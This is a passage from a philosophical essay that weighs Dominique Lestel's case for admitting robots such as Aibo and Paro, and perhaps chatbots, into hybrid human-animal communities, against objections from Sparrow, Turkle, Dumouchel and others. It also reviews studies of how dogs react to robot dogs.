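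*Machines insurrectionnelles* (Lestel and Killoffer, 2021) appeared three years later and pairs Lestel's text with a comic strip by Killoffer. Lestel wrote the text after fieldwork in robotics laboratories, including Venture's. The publisher describes robots as artificial intelligence with a peculiar kind of body, neither animal nor plant, and says that humans must constantly negotiate with them. Lestel wants people to stop thinking of autonomous robots purely as instruments. The book seems to have attracted few reviews, if any.

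Lestel returned to its main idea in a talk at a Sony laboratory in Paris on 23 October 2025. In his abstract, *Steps to an Ethology of Insurrectionary Machines* (Lestel, 2025), he defines insurrectionary machines as machines that occupy their position through their frictions with humans. They live with people more than they perform tasks for them. The category includes AI and "autonomous" robots, but also idols, dolls and puppets, which he says have existed in all cultures and since at least the Paleolithic.

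Friction is a better criterion than affection because it is harder to talk yourself into believing that something obstructs you. If a companion only ever pleases its owner, she may be seeing her own wishes in it. But friction alone is not enough, since a jammed printer obstructs people too. The reindeer in Kamchatka obstructed their herders because the animals were trying to reach a calving place. To make robots comparable, Lestel would have to show that they obstruct us because they have goals of their own. Friction also gives little support for including dolls, as he does, because they hardly obstruct anyone.

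The main example in the talk was Sophia, a humanoid robot that Hanson Robotics created in 2015 and that later received Saudi citizenship. Lestel asked what purpose such machines serve when they serve no purpose. According to AIPHI, the seminar that hosted him, he answered in part that they persuade us that we need them and force us to ask where the boundaries of the living lie. Sophia is a better example for that question about the living than for hybrid communities, because a government gave the robot its status all at once, whereas Lestel's communities form slowly, and it is not clear that anyone shares a life with Sophia.

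AIPHI's account also describes a worry that humanoid robots, which produce sentences without any clear frame of reference, make it so easy to "speak from nowhere" that people may come to doubt anything anyone says. Lestel had made a related point in 2017 about E.T.A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman", in which a young woman called Olympia turns out to be an automaton and people begin to doubt the humans around them. Some of the men ask their sweethearts to sing a little out of time, to be sure that they are not in love with a doll.

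The talk's other new theme was "existential capitalism", a market in artificial companions that console us for being only human. This market complicates the idea of negotiation, because some of what looks like negotiation with a robot may be negotiation with its manufacturer, which has interests whether or not the robot does. The 2017 article mostly discusses people and their robots, but a company that sells a companion also designs its affection and may be able to change it later through a software update. A breeder who sells a dog has no such power over its temperament.

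### Chatbots

Lestel seems not to have said publicly whether a chatbot could belong to a hybrid community, so any answer must be inferred from his criteria. Some of them support including chatbots. A chatbot responds to what the person using it has just said, which fits his preference for a point of view centred on that person. He also admires Turing's test, which takes place entirely in symbols.

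The French writer Loïc Hecht describes an experience of roughly this kind in *IA quelqu'un ?* (Hecht, 2026). He used ChatGPT as an editorial assistant while writing his book *La Simulation*, and at first nothing in its voice suggested to him that anyone was there. Then, in one intense conversation, he felt as if it were confiding in him. On the second-person view, ChatGPT may have been living for Hecht at that moment, even if it was only a tool for someone else using the same model. Lestel could accept this, because he allows what is living to vary from person to person. But a hybrid community has to last, and the long work of editing, which began without any sense of company, is closer to a shared life than that one conversation.

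It is also unclear what would count as the member in a chatbot's case. The child wanted her own Aibo and no other, whereas a chatbot's user might be attached to a model, a single conversation or a name that the company gives to successive models. If the company has trained the chatbot to be agreeable, it may also offer little friction. Lestel's abstract includes AI among the insurrectionary machines, but in the publisher's description of the book, these machines have bodies.

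Lestel's remark about speaking from nowhere may be the most serious obstacle to a chatbot's membership. He counts a being as living for me if its point of view encounters mine, and a speaker that literally speaks from nowhere has no point of view. If he meant only that listeners can't tell where the words come from, a chatbot has about as good a claim to membership as an Aibo.

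## Objections to admitting robots, and the evidence

### Deception

Sony advertised Aibo as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow, then a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, argues that it is wrong to give lonely old people robots presented this way. He says a dog can keep someone company because it has experiences of its own, so the two can share an experience. It also has needs, and feeding it is kind only because it would suffer if nobody did. An Aibo has no experiences, so it can't offer company or a chance to be kind.

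Sparrow grants that owners may enjoy a robot pet and even grieve for it. But he thinks such feelings improve a life only when their object deserves them. He also thinks nobody could love a robot as they love a dog without believing, at some level, that it loves them back. Owners who believe this fail in what he calls a weak duty to see the world as it is. A manufacturer that intends or foresees the mistake does something worse. He compares robot pets to a machine that convinces bedridden grandparents that they are going to dances and on skiing trips. Few of us would accept that as an answer to loneliness, even if the grandparents were happy and had agreed to it.

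Sparrow's argument is weakest on belief. Most owners know that an Aibo is a robot, and Sparrow answers that those who love it anyway must hold mistaken beliefs subconsciously. This is hard to disprove, since the only sign of the hidden belief is the affection it is meant to explain. Lestel (2011), in *Emerging Hybrids, Biodiversity & Human Future*, mentions the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, who had worked on the robot Kismet and must have understood what it was better than almost anyone. She still felt a strong sense of loss when she had to part with it, and another Kismet would not have been the same to her.

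The objection is much stronger when people cannot tell the robot from a living animal. A woman with dementia who believes Paro is a live seal, for example, has not chosen to enjoy a fiction.

In *The Animality to Come*, Lestel replies that Sparrow moralises to avoid asking what an Aibo is. He imagines a digital film in which sadists mutilate dogs. He thinks viewers would be disgusted, and rightly so, even though the dogs are only pixels and nobody suffers. He concludes that we cannot sort everything into real animals and mere images. But Sparrow could share the disgust and explain it by what the film reveals about the people who enjoy it.

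Lestel's main reply is that "the real is always negotiable". The philosopher Robert Nozick had used a machine like the one in Sparrow's comparison to argue that we want contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences. Lestel objects that Nozick takes for granted what counts as real, which is the interesting question. This may be fair when a family is deciding an Aibo's place in it. But the woman with dementia isn't negotiating, because the staff who gave her Paro have decided its status for her. People can negotiate a robot's status only if they know roughly what it is, so Lestel has his own reason to oppose deceiving them.

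He also suggests that ethics can work in reverse, so that treating a robot ethically may lead us to regard it as an other. Sparrow would probably say that this is how the delusion develops. But he concedes that his argument would no longer apply if engineers gave a robot a real personality, and that there would then presumably be nothing wrong with loving it.

### Saying "I love you"

According to Lestel, Sherry Turkle thinks we should not have robots that say things they cannot understand. Her example is a parent or grandparent who tells a robot "I love you" and hears the same words back. Her objection applies even when nobody is fooled. One could strengthen it by adding that these words commit a person to something. A daughter who tells her father she loves him lets him down if she never visits. A robot makes no such commitment, and people who get used to hearing the words without one may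 come to expect less of one another.

In 2011 Lestel shared much of Turkle's unease but put the responsibility on people. He wrote that we should not "sell out" the rich meaning of what makes us human to invite "rather primitive artifacts" into our intimate lives, which they might wreck. A few years later, in *The Animality to Come*, he described her as "obsessed with essentialist fears of another era". He again cited children who would not accept one Aibo in place of another, this time children Turkle had observed. This does not answer Turkle, because a child can be devoted to an Aibo that means nothing by its barking.

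Chatbots make her objection more pressing, since they talk far better than any robot of 2011. Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphisme*, expect people to be even more tempted to attribute minds to machines than to animals, partly because developers train language models on human writing to imitate humans. They accept that treating a system as if it had intentions can help predict what it does, but they hold that nothing in how these systems work justifies attributing intentions or emotions to them. They are too confident about emotions, because researchers do not agree on what produces feeling. Still, a chatbot's "I love you" is poor evidence of love, since training on human writing would lead it to produce the phrase whether or not it felt anything.

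### The turtles

Lestel's own warning in 2011 was more about animals than owners. He argues that Western technology has been at war with nature since the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave fire and skill to humans because they had been forgotten when the animals received their abilities. In his account, people first isolated themselves from nature, then enslaved it, then set out to eradicate it, and have now begun to replace it with artificial animals. Lestel fears that people will become unable to tell animals from artifacts and will also "sincerely prefer the latter". Turkle uses the term relational artifacts for devices that present themselves as having moods, and Lestel calls these devices "emotional traps". She had observed that we become attached to what we feed, and he adds that, worse, we become attached to what we pretend to feed.

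His main evidence comes from Turkle too. He says that adolescents she met at a zoo in Orlando found artificial turtles more alive than real ones. Turkle's own account, in *Alone Together* (2011), is different. She talked to children at a Darwin exhibition in New York, where they had seen live giant Galápagos tortoises that hardly moved. Several thought a robot would have done just as well, but they had not seen a robot tortoise to compare with the live ones. In Orlando, early visitors to Disney's Animal Kingdom complained that the live animals were less realistic than the mechanical ones elsewhere at Disney World.

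The children's remarks suggest that some of them saw little point in an animal being alive if it only sat there to be looked at. They do not show that children would rather live with a robot. They also do not bear on any of Lestel's three conditions, because nobody at an exhibition shares a life with the tortoise.

Lestel also cites the ecologist Gary Paul Nabhan, who found that more than half the children he surveyed in the south-western United States had never spent more than half an hour in a natural environment. But this loss of contact with nature happened without robots. Lestel's boldest hypothesis is that the preference for artificial turtles could be an evolutionary adaptation to a world with few animals left. Such an adaptation would take many generations in which people with that preference had more descendants, but Turkle was describing one generation of children. A more modest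 version is plausible, in which people who have never had much to do with animals may not miss them and may do little to save them.

Lestel rejects three responses to the destruction of nature: doing nothing, adding more technology of the same kind, and returning to a largely imaginary Eden. He proposes "connective technologies", which would connect people to nature instead of freeing them from it. His examples are meditation and indigenous techniques, including shamanic practices, which give engineers little guidance. *The Animality to Come* contains a better example, although Lestel does not call it connective. In 1999 the artist Eduardo Kac put a robot bat among the live ones in a cave at Rotterdam zoo, and visitors could perceive the cave through a simulation of bat sonar. Unlike an Aibo, which mostly attracts attention to itself, Kac's robot directed people's attention to the bats.

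Lestel responds very differently to the same turtles in the two texts. In 2011 he found the children's preference "very worrying". In the later essay he writes that we could let it worry us, but that it is better to understand what the children now count as an animal. He seems to have changed his mind about Turkle, but on robots he seems to hold both views. In his 2012 interview with Estebanez, between the two texts, he already combined regret about animals with enthusiasm for machines, and asked whether people might return to the animal through technology. In *The Animality to Come* he still asks which species will disappear because they cannot find a way to live with machines.

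This is not contradictory, since a robot could be a genuine companion and also displace dogs. A better companion would be more likely to displace them, so Lestel's objection becomes stronger as robots improve, while Sparrow's becomes weaker.

### A dog and an Aibo compared

It is unclear whether an Aibo interprets anything. The model that Sparrow describes could see, hear, balance, feel touch, recognise up to fifty spoken commands and chase a ball. Its world was limited, but so is a tick's. Warmth matters to the tick because it leads to blood, without which the tick will starve. Similarly, a dog that misreads its owner may miss its walk. But nothing seems to depend, for the Aibo, on whether it finds the ball.

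There are also better reasons to credit the dog with a mind than to credit Aibo with one. Nahon and colleagues consider four arguments that the philosopher Roger Crisp identified for attributing mental states to animals, based on their behaviour, their evolution, their nervous systems, and the fact that we cannot prove other humans have minds either. They rule out the argument from evolution for AI and find those from neurology and other minds very weak. The argument from behaviour remains, but engineers designed Aibo's behaviour to resemble a dog's.

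Kubinyi, Miklósi and colleagues (2004), in *Social behaviour of dogs encountering AIBO, an animal-like robot*, tested how 24 adult pet dogs and 16 juveniles aged four to five months responded to Aibo. Each dog encountered one of four partners: a remote-controlled car, a plain Aibo, an Aibo in a furry cover that smelled of puppy, or a real two-month-old puppy. In one situation, the dog could interact freely with its partner for a minute in a closed arena with its owner present. In the other, the partner appeared while the dog was eating. Both age groups distinguished to some extent between living and non-living partners, and the furry Aibo drew significantly more response than the car. According to Discover's *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?*, the puppy usually attracted the most interest, and adult dogs approached it and the furry Aibo faster than the plain Aibo or the car.

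Lestel cites the experiment when he writes that, to a dog, a robot dog is an intermediary creature, neither another dog nor a remote-controlled car. The results roughly fit this, but they depend heavily on the cover. The researchers had kept it in a puppy's sleeping box, so some of the dogs may have been responding to the smell. A minute is also too short to show anything like a shared life. Kubinyi and colleagues add that Aibo's limited movement made it a less effective partner, so a more agile robot might do better.

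Above all, the experiment tested only what the Aibo meant to the dogs. Shared meaning also requires the dogs to mean something to the Aibo, which the experiment did not test. The finding in *Dog Sit! Domestic Dogs (Canis familiaris) Follow a Robot's Sit Commands* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) has the same limit. A dog that sits at a robot's command has understood something about the command, but the robot can give the command without knowing what a dog is.

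Having interests is the hardest condition for an Aibo to meet, and Lestel himself explains why. In « Bêton », his paper on animals in cities, he predicted a boom in *animaubots*, robot animals that owners could shut in a cupboard during the holidays and program not to need a walk during the evening film. Lestel calls it a serious mistake to think that these robots can do without needs. An animal without needs is no longer an animal, he writes, and having to take a dog out is part of what makes it a real dog. Sparrow agrees that needs matter. He thinks pets involve us largely through the demands they make, and he doubts that a robot could be both convenient and as involving.

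Engineers can imitate needs. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet popular in the 1990s, prompted its owner to feed it and "died" if neglected, and Aibo had a drive to recharge itself. A flat battery is bad for an owner who wants to play, but it is hard to say how it is bad for the Aibo, which works as before once someone plugs it in. Sony even sold a memory card that turned an Aibo into an adult at once, whereas a puppy needs the months it spends growing up.

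The Canadian philosopher Paul Dumouchel gives another example in *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*, an interview with Huby and Ervas (2025). If twenty people in a care home all want to fuss over a dog, they will overwhelm it, whereas they can all fuss over Paro. Dumouchel counts this as an advantage of Paro. It also means the dog has an interest in how people treat it and Paro apparently does not.

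### One-sided feeling

People clearly become attached to machines, and this is most visible when a company withdraws one. After Sony stopped repairing its first Aibos in 2014, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, near Tokyo, held funerals for hundreds of them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, so the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Both cases are evidence about affects, but only human ones. They also suggest that people can become attached either to one particular robot or to a model that millions of others use and that, unlike a dead dog, can be restored.

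Dumouchel offers the most promising way to give the machine a part in the affects. He does not mention Lestel in his interview with Huby and Ervas, and he came to the subject differently, having written a book about emotions before he and Luisa Damiano began visiting Japanese robotics laboratories around 2007. He tells Huby and Ervas that emotions are public and that people settle them between themselves, and he thinks psychologists are wrong to treat them as private inner states. On his account, whether I like you depends partly on whether you like me, and vice versa, so neither of us can work out the answer alone and we find out by reacting to each other.

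If emotions work like this, a robot that reacts to its owner's moods could help determine what its owner feels, even if it had no inner life. This would help Lestel's case. But Dumouchel says that robots have no emotions, only reactions that engineers can program. He also allows that feelings may end up unequal, since I can go on liking someone who does not like me. His theory therefore makes it easier to see how a robot could influence affects than how it could share them.

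One-sided feeling may sometimes be enough for membership. A family can love a daughter in a coma who currently feels nothing for them, and nobody would say she had left the family. But she has interests that they can serve or neglect, and she shared meanings with them for years. An Aibo's claim to membership depends almost entirely on its owner's affection.

Dumouchel's other worry is that Paro "has no world". A dog notices a passing fly or brings back a stick, so its owner's bond with it includes other things, while a bond with Paro includes only Paro. He calls this "pure sociality" and thinks it can be harmful, because people who become fixated on one another may lose touch with everything else. He proposes giving robots objectives of their own that they pursue together with people. Lestel's idea of friction also requires such robots. By this standard, an Aibo chasing a ball does slightly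 better than Paro, and a shepherd and her dog do much better because their bond includes the sheep.

### Sorting the living from the made

In *Par-delà les non-humains* (2026), the biologist Thomas Heams and the sociologist Céline Lafontaine object to the category of "non-humans", which lets people group an Aibo with a dog. They neither discuss nor cite Lestel. Their main targets include the sociologist Bruno Latour, who describes networks of humans and "non-humans" and whom Estebanez names as an early influence on Lestel.

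They argue that the term "non-human" groups organisms with machines and even rocks, although people made the machines at particular times and for particular purposes. They trace this grouping to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication, which put humans, animals and machines on the same level. In their view, the category obscures a long history in which scientists and industrialists came to treat living beings as machines, and it makes that treatment harder to criticise.

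Like Lestel, Heams and Lafontaine reject defining life by a list of criteria, and they accept that living things are continuous with mineral matter. But they do not conclude that recognition decides what is living. For them, life is matter that has begun to move and adapt in a particular way. It has material conditions and is not "a bit everywhere". Living things combine regularity with errors and exploration, whereas machines in the classical sense depend on precision and repetition. Lestel's argument therefore has a gap at its first step, because someone can reject the list of criteria and still think that being alive is a fact about the organism.

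Their contrast between living things and machines is weaker now that engineers build systems that learn and behave unpredictably, although unpredictability alone would not make a robot alive. Their argument from history is stronger. Dogs are the product of billions of years of evolution, so anyone who breeds or genetically edits them is altering something they did not begin, whereas Sony created the Aibo.

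In 2011, Lestel might have agreed with much of this. He, too, criticized cybernetics for trying to build artificial animals, such as the robot tortoises that Grey Walter made in the mid-twentieth century. He thought this engineering aimed both to give people back the company that their science had cut them off from and to replace living beings with animal-like artifacts that were easier to manage.
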